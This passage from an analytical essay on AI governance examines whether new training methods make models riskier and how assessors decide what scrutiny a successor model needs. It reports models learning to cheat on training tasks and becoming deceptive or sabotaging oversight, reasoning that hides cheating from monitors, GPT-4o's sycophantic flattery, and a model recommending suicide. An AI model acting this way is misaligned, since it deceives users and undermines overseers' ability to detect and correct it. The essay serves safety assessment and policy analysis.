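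The synthetic documents may be part of the cause. In two of the four models, they raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Researchers who used reinforcement learning without such documents to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b to cheat found frequent cheating but almost no wider misalignment. Wang and colleagues found an intermediate result. A model that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight.

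Learning to cheat on training tasks seems to lead fairly often to cheating or deception in similar settings. Whether it leads to general malice depends on the model and on training details that outsiders usually cannot see.

The D term in reinforcement learning, a routine safeguard that limits how far a model moves from its starting point, can also make cheating harder to notice. Golechha and colleagues found that with a stronger limit, a model more often worked towards a genuine solution in its written reasoning and then submitted a cheat. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run, separate from any production model, that acted directly on the written reasoning. This also made the reasoning a less reliable sign of cheating, and evaluators would have no such sign from a model that did not reason in readable text.

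### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes in one update. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked good when tested on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

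The update passed its automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and began releasing it on 24 April. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear whether the thumbs-up reward caused most of the flattery by itself or the changes mattered only in combination. It also gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become.

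OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process had no test for it. The incident is therefore better evidence that a small change can bring out a known fault than that new methods cause unknown ones. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. An assessor using the novelty checklist would have noticed a new source of scores, but might well have given it a low grade.

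### New methods that helped or changed little

Narrow training can spread good behaviour much as it can spread bad behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two OpenAI models with equal compute. For one, they replaced 5% of the reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction.

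That model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another experiment, the new conversations were all about health, but the model also improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. A model trained on the full range of subjects also deteriorated less when the researchers later fine-tuned it on harmful medical answers.

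This is a stronger experiment than a comparison of two released models because compute was equal and the change in data was small. But OpenAI was testing its own method, partly with internal tests. The three declines also show that even a helpful change needs checking.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse, at least in its best-known form. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels.

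Some changes to training made little difference to whether narrow fine-tuning caused broader misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an attempt to prevent this misalignment by changing the pretraining data. Models trained on each of the four versions of the data still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the model that had started out best aligned.

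New methods have coincided with better behaviour over several generations of models. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for the beneficial traits they measured rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Many things changed between those models, so the trend doesn't establish which method helped, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that new training usually makes models behave worse.

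### Whether bigger changes had bigger effects

The size of a change was a poor guide to its effect in these cases.

| Change in training | Size of the change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | About 2.4% more compute at most | Mathematics score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code | About 6,000 examples | 6% misaligned answers to questions chosen in advance |
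| GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code | About 6,000 examples | No broad misalignment |
| Secure code after insecure code | About 120 examples | Misalignment nearly disappeared |
| Conversations rewarding good traits | 5% of the reinforcement learning data | Average gain of 9.1 points on 53 tests |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Several changes, expected to be subtle | Flattery bad enough for OpenAI to withdraw it |

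The effects in this table are in different units, so nobody can calculate a correlation from them. The two fine-tuning runs on code are the fairest comparison, because they used the same starting model, kind of task and amount of data. They would score the same on any measure based on compute or the number of examples, but only one caused broad misalignment. Inoculation prompting is an even smaller change, a few sentences in the training prompt, and it removed most of the misalignment that followed cheating.

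The size of a change in training is a better warning sign when the kind of change stays the same. Misalignment grew with the share of bad answers in the training data and with further training after the model had learned the task. A developer that doubles a kind of training known to cause problems has good reason to expect more of them. But no one has found a scaling law that predicts the effect of a new reward from the amount of training.

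So for model B, what the scorer rewarded is more informative than the tenfold increase in post-training compute. An accurate scorer might have made B more honest as well as more capable, while one that often rewarded confident mistakes might have caused harm even with a tenth of the compute.

### What a list of known cases leaves out

These cases are well known because something notable happened. Suppose developers make 1,000 changes to their training methods in a year and 20 cause a visible problem. If they write up all 20 but only 10 of the 980 harmless changes, two thirds of the published changes will have caused a problem, compared with 2% of all changes.

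OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it withdrew one of them for sycophancy. Even if these updates were a random sample, one failure in five would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. They are not a random sample, because OpenAI gave the total in a post explaining the failure.

Selection also affects experiments. Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate more than three times as high on the eight questions they chose as on the questions fixed in advance. Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually design their data to cause it, and some say that early attempts to produce it through reward hacking failed and went unpublished. Companies have the opposite incentive with their own safety methods and may be slow to publish the ones that failed.

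Harmful changes can also escape notice. While studying emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues came across an internal version of GPT-4o that recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. OpenAI had been using the model for its own evaluations without knowing about this behaviour. A problem that appeared only in rare conversations, or only in a company's internal work, might never reach a public list. Estimating how often new methods cause harm would require a full record of the changes developers made, including the uneventful ones, and only the developers have that record.

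## Deciding what further scrutiny a new model needs

There is no full record of how often new training methods cause harm, so an assessor has to judge how much of the evidence about a model's predecessor still applies to the new model. The assessor also has to decide how much further checking the remaining uncertainty justifies.

### Evidence that carries over from a predecessor

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out unusually detailed conditions for relying on old evidence. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it already understands. It makes this comparison separately for each risk. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;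 loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore rely on old results for biology but not for hacking.

The reference model needs either a full assessment that found its risks acceptable or a place on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must know its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards well, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

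1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer can disregard small gains that do not materially add to the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in design, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

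A model that meets these conditions still needs an assessment before release, but its developer can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Meeting the conditions saves the developer more work later, because it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to test the released model for that risk, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model meets the conditions for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the updated report that it would otherwise have to give the AI Office every six months.

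The conditions work best for a smaller model trained the same way as a larger one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models) together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two models.

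The conditions are less reliable for a new training method. The third covers only differences that the developer could reasonably expect to add risk, and the effects of an unfamiliar method are hard to predict. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned without an obvious gain in ability, so a comparison of benchmark scores could easily have missed the misalignment. Elsewhere, the Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to tell the AI Office how a model's training method and data differ from those of their other models. It also suggests reporting whether the model's written reasoning has become harder to read.

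Assessors also need to monitor whether the reference model keeps its status. If it loses that status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious fault, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it had skipped. That is long enough that a frontier developer may have already replaced the new model.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that changes another company's model becomes the new model's legal provider if the change used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model counts as a systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

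The Commission expects a change of this size to alter the model significantly, in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. It made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. Few modifications currently reach the limit.

The rule determines who is responsible for a model, but it is a poor guide to whether the model needs new tests. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used at most about a fourteenth of the limit, yet it greatly improved the model's performance in mathematics.

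The rule also does not cover a developer's changes to its own model. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose model A's developer had applied B's reinforcement learning to A, using 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A's training compute would have doubled, but the result would legally still be A. Another company that did the same would have used three times the limit and become the provider. Under the Code, the original developer must still update its safety report before releasing a version that further post-training has materially changed.

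### What companies treat as a minor update

Company policies mostly base further scrutiny on whether an update makes a model more capable. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's triggers both work this way, which leaves smaller updates exempt. Companies may also adopt the Code's conditions, since METR (2025) offers them a template with a section on similarly safe or safer models.

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users could count as minor under all these policies, because flattery is not an ability they track. A safer definition would count an update as minor only if the developer left the reward, the scorer and the data sources unchanged, and tests of both ability and behaviour showed no material difference.

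### When an old assurance expires

How long evidence from an earlier model stays useful depends on why that model seemed safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues on several grounds that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It judges that they probably have no strong hidden abilities and that their training was "somewhat unlikely" to have caused severe misalignment without anyone noticing. It also draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models and on tests of the new ones. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

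Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined these arguments for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

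If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, its good record says little about a more capable successor. Other assurances expire for other reasons:

| Why the earlier model seemed safe | What ends the assurance |
|---|---|
| It could not do the harmful task | A successor that might be able to |
| Similar models had behaved well | A change in the reward, the scorer or the data |
| Monitoring would have caught misbehaviour | A model that is better at avoiding notice, or a new use that nobody monitors |
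| Tests of the model found no problem | Further training, or signs that the model recognised the tests |

A model's limited ability already provides less assurance of safety than it used to. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish the limit. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on the trend among earlier models and on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR again relied heavily on what it knew about previous models.

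Once a model is too capable for the available tests to measure, evaluators have to rely more on evidence from its predecessors, just as that evidence is becoming less reliable. Harder tests would help, but METR would need to develop many more of them to find an upper limit on the model's capabilities by testing alone.

### Compute as a first filter

Assessors cannot examine every model this closely, so they need a way to choose. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best first filter. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and cloud companies can help verify it without revealing how the model works. A compute threshold is hard to evade, because using less compute generally makes a model less capable. And since compute costs money, a threshold mostly affects developers that can afford the extra work.

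Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and direct risk estimates are closer to what matters, but these are harder to produce and often come too late to help decide which models to examine. In their scheme, a high compute figure leads to notification and testing, and the test results determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could also require precautions based on compute alone, provided developers can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

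Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called existing compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Better data and training methods had allowed small models to overtake much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Known harms such as toxic text and leaks of memorised data increase with model size but appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, and governments had not justified that threshold or any other. Hooker also worried that governments would assign their few technical experts to hypothetical future models while models already in use caused harm.

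Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to pick out the models whose risk is worth measuring. A threshold can do that without measuring risk accurately itself. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, adds that without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no danger, and many start-ups could not afford them. Small models sometimes beat large ones, but the leading models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

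Later evidence supports both sides. R1-Zero and the many Claude models below 10^26 FLOP support Hooker's view that a fixed compute threshold can miss important models. Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later training usually added about 1% to that total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. Model B's reinforcement learning added 67%, so counting only pretraining would leave out the most unusual part of its training.

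However, Hooker mostly compares models' parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. Hooker's two proposed replacements also have problems. The first is a threshold that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models. If it covered the top 10% of 100 models, regulators would examine ten models whether none or thirty were dangerous. The second is an index combining several measures, which could track danger better but would need results from a finished model.

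A high compute figure is a good reason to test a model, but not to restrict it if the test results are reassuring. A model trained by an unfamiliar method should be tested even if its compute figure is low. Transformer considered a similar fix for reasoning models such as o1, either by counting reinforcement learning towards the compute threshold or by covering any model as capable as those above it, and admitted that this was "a bit of a fudge".

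### Rules based on ability, company or system

Capability triggers are based directly on what makes a model dangerous. They would cover a small distilled model that could help someone make a weapon, but not a huge model that could not. The Code of Practice already uses them for the final decision. For the four named risks, signatories must define levels by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. But the trigger works only if the tests draw out the model's full ability. The Code therefore calls for testers at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, which makes thorough testing expensive.

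Rules based on a company's size or spending avoid having to sort its models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the reasoning behind this approach, which is that a company's incentives, culture and decision-making shape how it handles every risk. Such rules can cover small models, distilled models and models that only staff use. A company could not escape them by spreading its compute over several training runs, and a developer that discovered a powerful, cheap method would have duties before using it. Spending is also fairly easy to audit. California's SB 27 would combine a spending test with its compute threshold.

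Goemans and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses. Company rules do little about models that anyone can download, licences could protect established firms from competitors, and compliance could turn into paperwork. A spending minimum would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

System-level rules apply to products built around a model, and the best argument for them is that many gains in ability come after training. Google connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger to make Big Sleep, the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Someone who tested only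 the original model could badly underestimate a system built around it. If a system is far more capable than the model inside it, the company that built the system is in the best position to test it.

These rules would be hard to put into practice. Thousands of companies build on each leading model, and a successful design can spread freely once it is known. Monitoring cloud computers for misuse would raise problems under privacy law. Critics also point out that the most impressive systems use leading models, so the model remains the best place to apply controls. Goemans and colleagues reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can get dangerous results without a leading one. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if other companies shared its responsibilities, but they want the rules to supplement checks on models, not replace them.

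The choice between these rules depends partly on when each can be applied. Compute and a description of the method are available before training, capability tests need at least a partly trained model, and system-level checks come later still. Company rules apply throughout. A regulator that used only one of these rules would leave some stage uncovered.

### What each kind of error costs

In an invented example of how two filters might work together, five of 100 new models are dangerous. The first filter flags models trained with a lot of compute, and the second also flags models trained by a new method.

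| | Compute only (invented) | Compute or new method (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 20 | 30 |
| Dangerous models caught | 4 | 5 |
| Harmless models flagged | 16 | 25 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 0 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 20% | 17% |

Even with the better-targeted filter, four of every five flagged models are false alarms. That error rate would be unacceptable if flagged models were banned, but it may be reasonable if flagging only leads to a test.

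The second filter flags ten more models, one of which is dangerous. That 10% rate is eight times the 1.25% rate among all 80 models that the compute filter did not flag, but it rests on a single dangerous model. Ten models picked at random from the 80 would include that model one time in eight. A regulator should want more evidence before concluding that a new method is a useful warning sign.

Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on the expected harm from missing a dangerous model. Suppose a full assessment costs $2 million, including the cost of a short delay, and recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time. The ten extra assessments cost $20 million, or $25 million for each dangerous model recognised. If one dangerous model in 50 would have gone on to cause a disaster, preventing each disaster costs $1.25 billion. That would be poor value if the disaster would have cost $1 billion,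 but good value if it would have cost $10 billion. If one dangerous model in five would have caused a disaster, the cost of preventing each one would fall to $125 million. Nobody knows the true fraction, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether the filter is worth using.

This calculation leaves out the safer methods that developers might avoid for fear of a false alarm, and any irreversible damage from a dangerous model that was missed.

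A cheap first round of tests can reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose light tests at $100,000 each clear 18 of the 25 harmless models and none of the dangerous ones. Testing all 30 models flagged by the broader filter costs $3 million, and fully assessing the remaining 12 costs $24 million. The total of $27 million is less than the $40 million needed to fully assess the 20 models flagged by compute alone, and the broader filter catches one more dangerous model.

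This advantage disappears if the light tests wrongly clear one of the five. They could well miss a fault that appears only in rare conversations or during weeks of unsupervised work. Training with a new scorer could cause such faults, so light tests of ability should not be enough to clear a model trained this way.

### Responses to a flagged model

The further scrutiny a model needs depends on what the assessor does not know. If the assessor is unsure what the model can do, more tests are usually the best response. The Code requires standard tests as well as open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviour. When the training method is new, asking the model and its predecessor the same questions is particularly useful because it shows what has changed.

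**Smaller trial runs** can isolate the effect of a method before a developer commits to it. B's developer could train two small models that differ only in who scores their answers. At 1% of B's compute, each would take about 490,000 hours on H100 chips, or about $1 million at $2 an hour. A reassuring result would not rule out a problem at full scale, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned every time.

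**Checkpoints during training** deal with that problem by testing the full-sized model before it is finished. The Code calls for light tests at set points, which signatories can define by compute, time or stage of development. If B's developer tested the model after each quarter of the reinforcement learning, it would waste at most 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP before noticing a problem that the tests could detect.

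*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI now combines testing with separate reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection.

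**Staged use** can reveal problems that tests miss while limiting the harm they do. The Code suggests starting with vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and withholding the model's parameters at first. This is a good response to moderate uncertainty, but a poor one if a single user could cause a disaster or the model might behave dangerously as soon as staff begin to use it.

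A delay gives a developer more time but produces no evidence by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

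The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If that estimate is right, the delay's value depends almost entirely on what Anthropic fixes during it. The 14-day wait gives staff a chance to find faults in a model before that model helps design the next one.

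The most drastic responses limit training or research. A signatory to the Code may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Governments could go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. California's narrower proposals would cap recursive self-improvement and limit some research by the largest companies.

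A cap on compute is comparatively easy to verify, but it gives developers a strong reason to look for methods that achieve more with less. It could therefore lead them to replace large, familiar training runs with smaller runs that use unfamiliar methods. Limits on research would address this, but inspectors would find new ideas much harder to detect than large data centers. Such limits might also prevent work on methods that make models safer, such as OpenAI's training on beneficial traits. The case for either kind of limit depends on a serious danger that testing would probably find too late, and an unfamiliar training method is not enough to establish that such a danger exists.

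### The decision for model B

Suppose that model A has passed a full assessment, and that model B has finished training but its developer's staff have not yet begun to use it. All the details of B's case are invented.

B does not qualify as "similarly safe or safer" compared with A for hacking, because the trend suggests a score of about 50% on the hacking tasks, against A's 40%, and the true score could be much higher. B does not qualify for loss of control either, because a new scorer supplied most of its rewards and could have changed its tendencies. The developer can reuse A's test questions, security arrangements and analysis of how attackers might misuse a model, but it should not reuse A's results.

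The developer should therefore keep B in an isolated environment for about two weeks and run three sets of checks. The first is a full hacking evaluation, with a generous compute budget for each attempt. The second compares A and B on flattery, cheating and sabotage of oversight. In the third, human experts grade 1,000 randomly chosen answers from B's reinforcement learning and count the wrong ones that the scorer rewarded.

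If the true share of rewarded wrong answers were 10%, this sample would measure it to within about two percentage points. A sensible limit is 3%, because Wang and colleagues saw the "toxic persona" become more active at 5% bad data, and the gap leaves room for sampling error. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and it is cautious because misalignment itself appeared only at higher shares.

| Result (invented) | What the developer should do |
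|---|---|
| Hacking score under 60%, scorer's errors under 3%, behaviour no worse than A's | Begin limited staff use with monitoring, then admit vetted customers |
| Hacking score of 60% or more | Restrict B to vetted security teams until safeguards catch up |
| Scorer's errors of 3% or more, but behaviour no worse than A's | Extend the behaviour tests to longer, open-ended tasks before any staff use |
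| Behaviour clearly worse than A's | Retrain the affected stage or correct it with further training, then repeat all the tests |

The 60% limit assumes that the developer designed its current safeguards for models below that level. If more than one row applies, the developer should meet the requirements of each. Even if the results are good, it should keep B's parameters private for the first few months, because releasing them is the only step it can't reverse.

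Releasing B based on A's record would save two weeks and perhaps a few million dollars, while B's main training stages cost about $98 million at $2 per chip-hour. That saving is too small to justify guessing about B's hacking ability or its scorer. Stopping B altogether would be just as hard to justify, because its compute is only 2.5 times A's, ten earlier models also learned largely from another model's scores, and nobody has found a fault yet.

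An outside evaluator should reach the same decision if the developer reveals how it scored B's answers. If the developer describes the stage only as "expanded reinforcement learning", the evaluator should assume that the scorer is new and give no assurance about B's behaviour until the developer provides the details. The developer should not use the same scorer to train B's successor until the experts have finished marking the sample, because an undetected fault in the scorer could affect both models.
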